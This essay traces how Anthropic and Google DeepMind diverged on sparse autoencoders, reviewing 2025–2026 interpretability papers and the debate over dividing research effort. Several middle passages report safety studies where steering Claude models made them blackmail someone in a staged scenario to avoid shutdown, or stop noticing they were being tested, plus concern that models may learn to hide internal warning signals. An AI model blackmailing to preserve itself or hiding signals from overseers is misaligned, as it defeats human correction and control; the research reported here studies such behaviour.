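Anthropic's J-lens is not a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and neither are most of the tools in the company's recent interpretability papers. Yet people usually describe Anthropic as the laboratory that stayed with SAEs when Google DeepMind moved away. To explain why the two laboratories diverged, we first need to know what Anthropic continued.

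### From latents to circuits

On 27 March 2025, Anthropic published two studies, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used cross-layer transcoders to trace a model's computation step by step. Unlike an SAE, a cross-layer transcoder lets researchers estimate how much each latent contributes to later ones. They draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which shows how latents affected later ones and the model's answer for a single prompt.

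In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a circuit that a model uses to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A latent for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with a latent for "capital" activates one for Austin. A list of active latents might include Texas, but it would not show that the answer depended on it. Amodei added that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

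These studies appeared in the same month as Google DeepMind's negative results, so Anthropic must have done most of the work before seeing those results. But Anthropic kept developing the method afterwards. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated copy of the research team's publication feed, lists a new approach to transcoders in July 2025, a paper on how transcoders can go wrong in August, and a note on initialising dictionaries in October.

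Anthropic's researchers also followed work on SAEs outside language. In the *Circuits Updates* for July 2025, Sam Zimmerman reviewed five studies of models that biologists use for proteins, DNA and gene activity. In one study, a latent fired on proteins that contain a pattern called the Nudix box motif. It also fired on a protein whose entry in a standard database omitted the motif. Researchers confirmed from a second database that the protein has it, so the finding did not depend on trusting the SAE. The case for SAEs is still strongest for discoveries of this kind, although a simpler method might have found the same omission.

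### The research of 2026

The feed lists seven pieces of research between December 2025 and July 2026.

| Date | Subject | Main tool | Relation to SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Answering questions about activations | Activation oracle | Something else |
| 2 April 2026 | Emotion concepts | Average activations on labelled stories | Something else |
| 4 May 2026 | Attention heads, which move information between tokens | Interactive visualisation | Something else |
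| 7 May 2026 | Describing activations in words | Natural-language autoencoder | Something else, though it also learns by reconstruction |
| 1 June 2026 (the May update) | Which latents steer a model | Cross-layer transcoder | Descendant |
| 30 June 2026 | Summarising a turn of conversation | Turn-averaged SAE | SAE |
| 6 July 2026 | A "global workspace" in Claude | J-lens | Something else, with SAE latents as a check |

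The April paper used a method that needs no dictionary. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked why Claude sometimes appears to react emotionally. They listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each. To get a direction for "desperate", they averaged the model's activations over the stories about desperate characters and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text. This is a more careful version of difference-in-means, one of the simple baselines in AxBench.

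The directions affected the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" direction lowered it by 303. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, co-wrote the paper. The team knew in advance which concepts it wanted and, like most researchers in that position, did well with a simple method.

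The May update addressed a problem with steering, which is that latents that look alike can have different effects. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found two transcoder latents that both fired on the word "green" and made green-related words more likely. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. They then looked at which later latents each one feeds into. The first was connected to latents for naming colours, and the second to latents for the hexadecimal codes that represent colours in software. This suggested that the second latent would matter for questions about colour codes. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second latent, the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

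Lakatos would have given credit for this, because the connections between latents led to a correct prediction that the usual descriptions did not suggest. An SAE covers only one point in the model, so it doesn't supply these connections on its own.

The wider test was less impressive. Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, only one of which changed the model's answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the latents in each group by how likely they were to be the right one. For a group of $n$ latents, the score was

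$$\frac{\text{rank given to the right latent} - 1}{n - 1}$$

so always ranking it first scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5 on average. Using only the texts on which each latent fired most strongly, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the later latents brought this down to 0.381, and adding the words that each latent promotes as well brought it to 0.355. In a group of five, that moves the right latent from an average place of about 2.8 to about 2.4, where guessing gives 3. The first score is close to guessing partly because the groups contained latents chosen to look alike. Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and ten groups are too few to support much more.

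Goel and colleagues also applied the method to a safety problem, testing several latents related to desperation on Claude Haiku 4.5 in a staged scenario where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. Only one of these latents was connected to later latents about acting on desperation. Turning it up made the model blackmail, while turning up the others had no effect. Isaac Kauvar worked on both this update and the emotion paper, which had already derived a "desperate" direction from stories. But the update does not compare the latent with that direction, so it doesn't show that a transcoder was needed to get this result.

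The June update is the only one of the seven that trained a new kind of SAE. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, call SAEs "a valuable tool" for studying safety-related behaviour. They say researchers usually start with transcripts of worrying model behaviour, look for the active latents, and use them as probes or in attribution graphs. But an SAE works on one token at a time. If 50 latents are active on each token of a 500-token reply, a researcher has 25,000 activations to look through, many of which concern syntax or particular words.

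Der and colleagues averaged the activations over each turn of a conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which in this example would leave 50 latents to read. They tried it on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In one conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it, and the assistant answered 95. The strongest latents in an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the turn-averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But those latents were worse for picking out the right turn from ten (74% correct, against 95% for ordinary latents), because ordinary latents often contain exact words from the text.

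These tests compare one SAE with another, so they don't show an auditor what the latents add to what a language model can notice by reading the conversation, such as that 95 contains a 9. The project was also a small one from the Anthropic Fellows Program, using a model with 7 billion parameters, so it shows that Anthropic is still interested in SAEs but not that it is spending heavily on them.

### The J-lens and what it left for SAEs to do

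*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the J-lens (Jacobian lens). The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many processes at once. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude by finding activity the model could put into words.

To build the lens for a layer $\ell$, they measured how a tiny change in the activations $h_{\ell,t}$ at one token $t$ would change the final layer's activations at that token or a later one, $t'$. Then they averaged over tokens and a thousand prompts:

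$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Multiplying an activation by this matrix, then applying the model's last step for turning activations into words, gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. This method doesn't require training a dictionary or labelling latents.

The researchers used the J-lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail scenario like the one above. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" ranked highly before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In 2025, Anthropic had tried both SAE latents and a simple steering vector for the same purpose, which the J-lens now achieved without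 either.

SAEs had a smaller role in the paper, as a check on the new lens. The part of the activity that the lens can read accounts for at most 10% of the variance, and most SAE latents lie outside it. The researchers sorted the latents by how closely they matched the lens's directions and measured how strongly the model's next layer amplified them. It amplified the best-matching latents most, and in some layers more than the lens's own directions, possibly because the lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token. The SAE latents may therefore be closer to what the model uses in those layers. This useful result required an already trained SAE.

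The latents that the lens cannot capture mostly concern syntax and other bookkeeping, which Der and colleagues also complained about. Whether that counts against SAEs depends on what they are for. An auditor looking for deception has little use for thousands of latents about grammar. But a model does a lot of grammatical work, so a dictionary that left it out would describe the model incompletely.

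### Patience with a goal

Anthropic's move from SAEs to transcoders and crosscoders in 2025 was a change within one programme. The programme's core was arguably the claim that a network can recover a model's own directions by learning, without labels, to reconstruct the model's activity from a few latents. Transcoders apply the same claim to the model's computation. Christopher Potts notes in *Methodological disaster zone* that Anthropic seemed to leave SAEs behind in March 2025, but he also argues that the underlying philosophy is the same. Both approaches rely on the idea that a sparse version of a model can be faithful enough to explain it. Google DeepMind found that transcoders and crosscoders had similar strengths and weaknesses to SAEs.

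Most of the 2026 tools don't depend on the claim that training an SAE recovers the directions a model uses. The emotion directions start from labels, and the J-lens starts from the model's vocabulary. An activation oracle answers questions in sentences. A natural-language autoencoder does reconstruct activations, but it passes them through a written description instead of a short list of latents. Even if one of these tools proves excellent, that will be little evidence about whether the claim is true.

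Anthropic has therefore been more patient with the goal of reading a model's internal activity than with any one method. SAEs are still one of its tools, though no longer the central one, and some of the theory behind them remains in use. The workspace paper describes activations as sums of a few directions from a set larger than the number of dimensions, and treats the J-lens directions as part of that set.

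### Amodei's race

Amodei argued for investing more in interpretability first because testing a model from outside has limits. A deceptive model's answers are poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, and he compared relying on them to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that it would be basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how they work. He therefore saw interpretability as being in a race with AI progress. Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, with the goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems".

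He also bet that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan for AI, reliably diagnosing problems even in very advanced models. That would be between 2030 and 2035, well after he feared the most powerful systems might arrive. He proposed to gain time partly through export controls on chips, which might give democracies a lead they could use to work on interpretability.

Few research programmes publish a dated target, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. But the target is incomplete as a review date, because Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most", name a judge or explain what Anthropic would do if it missed. AuditBench, published in March 2026, provides some evidence of how far off the target is. An AI agent with the best available tools found the hidden behaviour only a little over half the time, and those tools did not look inside the model. The target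 also concerns interpretability as a whole, so Anthropic could reach it with the J-lens and activation oracles without showing that SAEs had deserved the patience.

Amodei based his optimism on recent results, especially the circuits and the auditing game, in which teams looked for a hidden goal in a model. The auditing game is weaker support than it seemed, since a semantic search of the training data could also have found the goal. He also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so by his figures Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them. The 30 million figure seems to come from the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, which had 34 million latents. About 65% of those had stopped firing, which leaves about 12 million, or a little over 1% of a billion. Amodei took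 the gap as a reason to keep going, but a sceptic could doubt that larger dictionaries will ever close it.

Amodei also had commercial reasons. Companies that assess mortgages, for example, have a legal duty to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model that nobody understands. Anthropic planned to sell interpretability to customers who value explanations, and Amodei told competitors that if they didn't like this, they should invest more in interpretability too. He said Google DeepMind was one of the companies that should invest more, a month after its team had moved away from SAEs.

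### Qualitative research in a young field

Amodei explains why interpretability matters, but not why researchers should continue with a method that loses on benchmarks. The best source for that is an older Anthropic essay, *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), in which Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn argued that young sciences depend on observations that nobody has yet learned to measure. Biologists discovered cells by looking through a microscope, decades before anyone could use white blood cell counts in medicine. Olah and Jermyn wrote that interpretability is at the earlier stage, when researchers do not even agree that "features" are the right thing to look for.

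They distrust measurement at this stage because a carefully measured score can still miss the property it was meant to track. This had happened to Anthropic in a study of a new way to train dictionaries. The summary statistics looked promising, and the team saw that they were misleading only when it read through the features.

Numbers are also most useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses. A physicist in the 1800s who listed every explanation they could think of for the sun's energy would have left out nuclear physics, and measurements that only compared the listed explanations could not have suggested it. Researchers in that position need observations detailed enough to suggest new ideas. Olah and Jermyn recommend Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations*, on how mathematicians find the right definitions by working through examples.

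They accept that people easily fool themselves this way, so they propose a test they call the signal of structure. An observation is trustworthy if it has a pattern that is too complex to be noise and cannot have come from the instrument or anything else besides the object being observed. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells pass the test, but some pictures of a vision network's attention fail it, because most of their structure comes from the original photograph.

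This demanding test counts against some of the early enthusiasm for SAEs. When a latent fires only on recipes, much of that striking pattern may come from the text. Korznikov and colleagues built partly random dictionaries whose latents were almost as easy to describe as a normal SAE's. A readable latent is therefore not enough by Olah and Jermyn's own standard. The Dallas example is better evidence, because the order in which the latents activate each other is not written in the question.

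Google DeepMind's team came to distrust its reconstruction scores for a similar reason. Olah and Jermyn's remedy was to look at the features more closely, whereas Google DeepMind tried the method on a practical task.

Potts answers Olah and Jermyn in the notes to *Methodological disaster zone*. He sympathises with them, but he began his career in linguistics, which still works in this exploratory way. Noam Chomsky presented Minimalism in 1995 as a "program" for research, and more than thirty years later, Potts says, linguists joke that it is still only a program. He also thinks a field without benchmarks is harder on outsiders. People will listen to an unusual idea if it does well on a shared test, but without one, attention goes to the groups that are already popular. He admits to some sour grapes, since Anthropic's ideas get attention whatever they score.

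Potts agrees that benchmarks can lead people to make small improvements to old ideas instead of trying new ones. But he thinks researchers can explore freely and still compare their methods on equal terms. AxBench cost so little that he thinks Anthropic could make a new version every week without noticing the expense.

This is a good reply, and it is compatible with Olah and Jermyn's essay, since they favour numbers where appropriate. It also addresses a weakness in their position that Feyerabend would have recognised. The argument that "the field is young" has no time limit, so on its own it can excuse any bad result indefinitely. Regular comparison with simple methods would give funders results to examine without stopping anyone from exploring. But the benchmark would have to test what Anthropic mostly values SAEs for, which is finding concepts that nobody has named yet. AxBench only measures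 detection and steering for concepts that have already been named.

### Explaining the divergence

Google DeepMind's team and Amodei both thought very powerful AI might be only a few years away, but they drew different conclusions. Google DeepMind's team took this as a reason to prefer work that produces benefits quickly, while Amodei took it as a reason to put more into interpretability before such AI arrives. The documents therefore do not support the explanation, sometimes given, that the laboratories diverged because they expected very powerful AI at different times.

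The laboratories state different aims. Google DeepMind gave up the aim of near-complete reverse-engineering in December 2025, while Amodei wrote of an instrument that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. A laboratory that wants to check a model for every kind of problem needs tools that find things nobody thought to name, which favours SAEs. A team that works on one chosen problem at a time can usually collect examples of it and use a simple method. It is reasonable to infer that this difference led Anthropic to keep its dictionaries, but it explains only part of the divergence, because Google DeepMind had moved away from SAEs nine months before it announced its change of aim. The scan Amodei hopes for also needs only a high probability of catching a wide range of problems, which is far less than a complete account of the model.

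The best-documented explanation for the divergence is that the laboratories view evidence differently. Google DeepMind reports, based on what Jack Lindsey told it, that his team of five at Anthropic starts from an interesting question or a strange behaviour and tries everything, including latents, probes, steering and inserting words into the model's output, until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them.

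The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how a proxy task could mislead researchers. They began when someone wondered what would happen if the model were steered towards thinking that it was in real use. Steered this way, it blackmailed more often. Many steering vectors stopped the model from remarking that it was in a test but did not change whether it blackmailed anyone. A team whose proxy task was to stop those remarks could have declared success with any of these vectors. It would not have been sensible for the team to aim for more blackmail either, because choosing the vector that produced the most would have spoiled the measurement.

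Someone who works like this has less reason to give up SAEs when they lose to a linear probe, because a latent can suggest a valuable idea even if it is a poor detector. Sam Marks, also at Anthropic, had never counted on SAEs being complete. He took many of their defeats as evidence against interpretability in general, which is no reason to switch to another interpretability method. But these are the views of individual researchers, and we are inferring that they shaped the company's decisions. Amodei's hopes were much closer to those Marks thought people should revise.

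Google DeepMind partly credits the success of Lindsey's approach to his team's early access to new Claude models. That access is documented, but it can't explain why the laboratories diverged, because Google DeepMind's researchers have access to Gemini and its training data. They have searched Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts and found some awareness of tests and signs of what they called frustration. The two laboratories differ much less from each other in early access than they do from university groups.

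How easily each laboratory can use that access may matter more. Google DeepMind found that applying methods that use a model's internals to Gemini 2.5 Pro took a lot of resources. It also says that which methods count as simple depends on the circumstances, and that anyone who already has cross-layer transcoders and can easily make attribution graphs should treat them as standard tools. Anthropic's researchers are in that position. If continuing would take one laboratory more resources than another, the two could apply the same stopping rule to the same evidence and rightly make different choices.

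No document from Anthropic gives this as a reason, so it is an inference. It is also limited, because each dictionary fits only one model. Anthropic releases new models often, and Der and colleagues mention that the company used latents in assessing Claude Opus 4.6, so it has continued to pay for new dictionaries. The software and the skill of the people who use it carry over from one model to the next, which makes each new dictionary less expensive but not free.

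Anthropic also had more to lose by stopping. Its founders made interpretability central to the company from the start. By April 2025 it had a public target and a commercial plan, and Amodei expected that scans of a model's internals would probably become a key part of how it tests its most capable models before release. These commitments are on record, but there is no record of how they influenced Anthropic's judgement of SAEs. A company that has promised results has a motive to read mixed evidence generously, which is one more reason to want an outside judge. Google DeepMind's team denies that it turned to practical work to prove its worth to Google. Anthropic's commitments are to interpretability rather than to SAEs, so it can keep all of them while using SAEs less each year.

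The laboratories probably diverged mainly because they held different views of evidence and had different tools ready. Both differences would lead Anthropic to keep using SAEs for discovery even if it accepted every result Google DeepMind published.

### How much of the gap remains

The laboratories' day-to-day research has become rather similar. Both use simple steering when they know what they are looking for. Both still train SAEs, Google DeepMind for the Gemma Scope 2 collection and Anthropic for its audits and the fellows' project. Google DeepMind calls SAEs "a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery", and Der and colleagues describe using them this way, taking ideas from the latents about what to investigate. Neel Nanda has worked on an improved version of the J-lens, which Anthropic invented. Several Anthropic researchers, including Lindsey and Marks, commented on drafts of Google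 DeepMind's post about its pragmatic approach, and the post's leading example of good pragmatic work is Lindsey's study of Sonnet 4.5.

By 2026, it is therefore mostly wrong to say that one laboratory abandoned SAEs and the other remained committed to them. That description was more accurate in the spring of 2025, when Google DeepMind had just stopped trying to improve SAEs and Anthropic had just published its largest results with methods derived from them.

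Two differences remain between the laboratories. Anthropic still works to improve dictionaries through small projects, such as turn-averaging and studying connections between latents, while Google DeepMind gives such research low priority. Anthropic also routinely uses dictionaries on its newest commercial models. Publications are a poor guide to budgets, so the laboratories' spending could differ by more or less than their papers suggest.

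Anthropic's continued use of SAEs may not justify funding new ones elsewhere. Its researchers find them worth using on models that they can study before anyone else, with software and experience that they already have. A university group would first have to pay to develop that software and experience. Judging by the 2026 papers, it could learn a good deal about a model from averaged activations or a J-lens at a fraction of the cost.

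## Dividing effort across the field

A university group may be right to leave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to laboratories that already have the software and experience. But if every group does this, hardly anyone outside Anthropic will work on SAEs, an outcome no group chose. So it matters whether advice about where to work is meant for the next researcher or for the whole field. Somebody might think SAEs deserve fifty researchers and still tell a new student to work on something else if eighty people already work on them.

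### The calls to move people elsewhere

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues gave a reason to think that the field had put too much effort into SAEs. The best justification for so much work had been the hope that SAEs would transform everything else researchers wanted to do with interpretability, and that now looked less likely. A smaller expected benefit does justify less effort. But they did not estimate how many people worked on SAEs or how many should have, so a reader can't tell whether a few of those researchers should move to other work or most of them.

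They also recommended that some of the remaining SAE researchers spend much less time on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding out what limits SAEs in practical tasks. They suggested looking for ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality with much less compute, or for other clustering methods with similar effects.

In a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues mainly that one more researcher is likely to achieve more by working on safety-related tasks in modern models than by trying to reverse-engineer a network. One reason is that fewer people have explored the interpretability of reasoning models than SAEs, so the team thinks it is much easier to have a large impact there. It still wants ambitious reverse-engineering to be "one bet among several". The team found it "pretty hard to tell" whether too many people were working on that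 bet. Its impression was that most of the field preferred curiosity-driven basic science, which is a much wider category. The advice may well be right, but it depends on how many people work on each approach, which nobody has published, and it will become less accurate as people follow it.

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) called for a much larger shift. It appeared in May, a month after Amodei had asked for more investment. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The article compares language models to the weather and the brain. Meteorologists do not follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron, because the useful regularities in such systems appear at a higher level.

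Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any short explanation of a frontier model has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can take in perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably build a far smaller model that did the same.

This is a strong argument against expecting anyone to understand a whole frontier model, and against any safety guarantee that depends on such understanding. It is a weaker argument against trying to explain one behaviour at a time. The comparison with the weather also doesn't show that studying small parts is useless. Physicists explained heat by the motion of molecules without following each one, and their theory was one of Lakatos's examples of a programme that succeeded after decades of patience.

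The second half of the article reviews the field's record. In 2021, researchers found a clear theme in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the theme disappeared when they used a different collection of text. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, does one task. The team found a group of components that seemed responsible, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott include SAEs in the same list and conclude that the returns from a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent".

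That conclusion goes too far. The AxBench co-author Christopher Potts answered this kind of criticism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of tracing an image classifier's decisions to build a better classifier. Later, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, led to better designs for a rival kind of language model. These benefits are real, but none came from SAEs, and making models more capable doesn't help funders who supported interpretability in order to make AI safer.

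Hendrycks and Hiscott would put more effort into representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he is partly recommending his own work. Steering vectors, a related method, have a mixed record. Anthropic used one to help test Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in AxBench they steered models far less well than prompting did.

The two approaches also overlap more than the article suggests. A reader who fine-tuned a small Llama model on Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* replied that removing 13 of 15 SAE features barely changed the model's predictions. But some groups of features that fired together had two to seven times the effect of the best single feature. If this holds in other models, SAEs could supply some of the higher-level patterns that Hendrycks and Hiscott want people to study.

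Although the article is forceful, it calls for the field to "scale down" its spending on mechanistic interpretability, not to end it. Google DeepMind therefore agrees with it about the direction of change but disagrees about how far to go.

### The calls to persist

Garriga-Alonso thinks the retreat from SAEs was an overcorrection. He argues mainly that researchers haven't tried obvious improvements. For example, an SAE could use earlier tokens, as the model does, when it chooses which latents to activate. Researchers could also use reinforcement learning to choose latents, and keep adding new ones while discarding those that do badly. Or the theory may need changing. Concepts might be points between a few extreme examples, instead of directions, and a dictionary built on that assumption might work better.

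He also points out that an imperfect SAE can still be useful for tracing circuits. Researchers add one extra node that holds whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. If that node matters for the behaviour, they know the SAE has missed something important, and if it doesn't, they can trust the circuit more.

These are good reasons for some people to keep working on SAEs, but they don't establish how many should. Garriga-Alonso also doesn't say which practical score each repair should raise. His stronger claim, that finding a model's concepts is the only way to make progress on fully understanding it, is doubtful now that other researchers are decomposing models' weights or neurons instead.

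Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of full understanding, and its argument does not depend on SAEs. Gao compares today's methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which takes many experiments and often misleads. A programmer who switches to a proper debugger may discover several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects advanced AI to differ greatly from current models, and argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working.

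Google DeepMind complained that ambitious work lacks good feedback. Gao replies that such work has plenty of demanding tests. One is to replace a model's activations with ones predicted from a written explanation and see whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests that Gao and colleagues can think of, so researchers use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time. Scores of zero leave room to measure progress, but they can't help a funder choose between methods. Gao admits that tightening the tests also creates a bad incentive, because a paper that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than an older one that met a looser one.

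The most substantial criticism came from a reader who asked what "full understanding" means. No person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Full understanding might instead mean being able to answer any particular question, given enough time, but being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowing all the detail. That leaves good arguments without certainty, and the reader saw no reason to call that goal ambitious instead of pragmatic.

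Another post from the same month, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, addresses the first difficulty by proposing to train an AI assistant to hold the complete understanding and answer people's questions. People would then have to check whether its answers are true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* quotes Anthropic's warning that its natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, could describe structure that isn't there.

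Gao's critic nevertheless liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted the field to keep pursuing them, partly because they seem more likely to carry over to very different AI systems. Another reader also wanted to keep them, because developers who use a warning signal from inside a model to correct it may teach the model to hide the signal, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. That reader thought a project should count as "promising" if it could produce results after ten years of effort. Hardly anyone in these exchanges wanted the field to do only one kind of work. The participants disagreed about how much effort each kind should get, but none of them proposed specific proportions.

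### Other attempts at deep understanding

Researchers can leave SAEs without giving up the ambitious goal. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models to be easier to interpret from the start. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. As a result, each neuron has only a few connections.

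The team at OpenAI chose 20 simple tasks in Python code and searched for the smallest circuit in the model that could do each one while every other part was held at its average activity. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. One neuron detects any quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text.

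A second circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the whole text. This led to the surprising prediction that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly. The model failed in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Lakatos would have counted this as progress, because the explanation led to a new fact about models the team had not analysed.

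The main obstacle is the amount of compute that weight-sparse models need. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues call them "extremely inefficient" to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the project as "a very ambitious bet". The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still reports that the models are hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even small ones remain largely unexplained. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used an automated procedure to look for a meaning in each weight that mattered to the model's predictions, and found one for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary ones.

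It is also unclear how much people can learn about an ordinary model by studying a sparse one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention in GPT-2 sparse through further training. The parts that mattered most before and after this training overlapped more than chance would predict, but only to a limited degree, so the training had partly reorganised the computation. OpenAI's team has tried to connect the two kinds of model with trained "bridges" that translate the activity of one into that of the other. As the team notes, each bridge is a sort of SAE, so this approach could have some of the same faults.

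Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, went back to ordinary neurons, which most of the field had set aside as too muddled to interpret. Earlier comparisons had usually measured the output of a whole block of neurons, after the model had mixed their signals. By measuring each neuron before the mixing, Arora and colleagues got circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's contribution as well, they needed only about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce almost perfectly how the model makes a verb agree with its subject. The circuits were as small as those built from SAE latents.

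They also repeated Anthropic's example of naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they chose 23 of them by hand. Those 23 fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found with cross-layer transcoders. Changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's answer. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one neuron was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

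Even a small circuit can be hard to interpret. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, according to its automatic description, and Arora and colleagues concede that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They are also prominent critics of SAEs who led the work on AxBench. But the method needs no dictionary, so a group without a large computing budget can use it. Any proposal to train a new dictionary should now include ordinary neurons among its baselines.

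Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights instead of its activity. It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of many simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. The pieces are trained so that the model needs only a few of them for any given text, and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. In the newest version, an adversary searches for the combinations whose removal would change the output most.

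The method has scaled up quickly, but it started with small models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) described the method's predecessor as needing an impractical amount of compute, and its replacement worked on models only slightly larger. By April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) had applied a further version to a language model with 67 million parameters. Compared with transcoders, this version needed fewer active parts for the same accuracy under standard training and was less prone to splitting one concept into several. Its parts were about as easy to interpret. The team also used its understanding of some parts to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emotions. But Llama 3.1 8B has about 120 times as many parameters as this model, and frontier models are far larger still.

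Lee Sharkey, who worked on both papers, also co-wrote the 2023 SAE paper by Cunningham and colleagues. According to Garriga-Alonso, Sharkey's group gave up on SAEs because of theoretical doubts about how models represent concepts. That decision gave the field a new method, which might have come later if the group had been more patient.

Other ambitious work doesn't begin with a dictionary. In *Returning to ARC*, the new executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of network behaviour and use them to detect misalignment. The director expects the organisation to grow rapidly.

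### How many people to put on the second-best method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asked how a scientific community should divide itself between two methods when one looks better. He imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule, either by studying it with X-rays or by building models of it. If each chemist picks the method more likely to succeed, they all pick the same one. But after the first few dozen, another chemist adds very little to that method and might add more to the weaker one. The community can therefore do better if some members work on the method they all consider second-best. Feyerabend had wanted rival theories because they expose each other's faults, whereas Kitcher's argument holds even if work on one method never informs work on the other.

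An invented example shows how large the benefit can be. Suppose $a$ people work on method A and $b$ on method B, and the chances of success are

$$P_A = 0.6\,(1-e^{-a/20}), \qquad P_B = 0.3\,(1-e^{-b/20})$$

Each extra person helps less than the one before. However many people join, A's chance of success never exceeds 60%, and B's never exceeds 30%. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is $1-(1-P_A)(1-P_B)$. The last column of the table changes one assumption, which is explained below the table.

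| People on A | People on B | Chance of a success, independent methods | Chance of a success, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| 37 | 3 | 52.6% | 51.2% |
| 32 | 8 | 53.0% | 49.9% |
| 20 | 20 | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| 0 | 40 | 25.9% | 25.9% |

If the methods are independent, the best division is about 32 people on A and 8 on the other, but this beats putting everyone on A by only about one percentage point. An even split is worse than no split. Only modest diversity is therefore worthwhile here, and with fewer than about 25 people it is best to put everyone on A.

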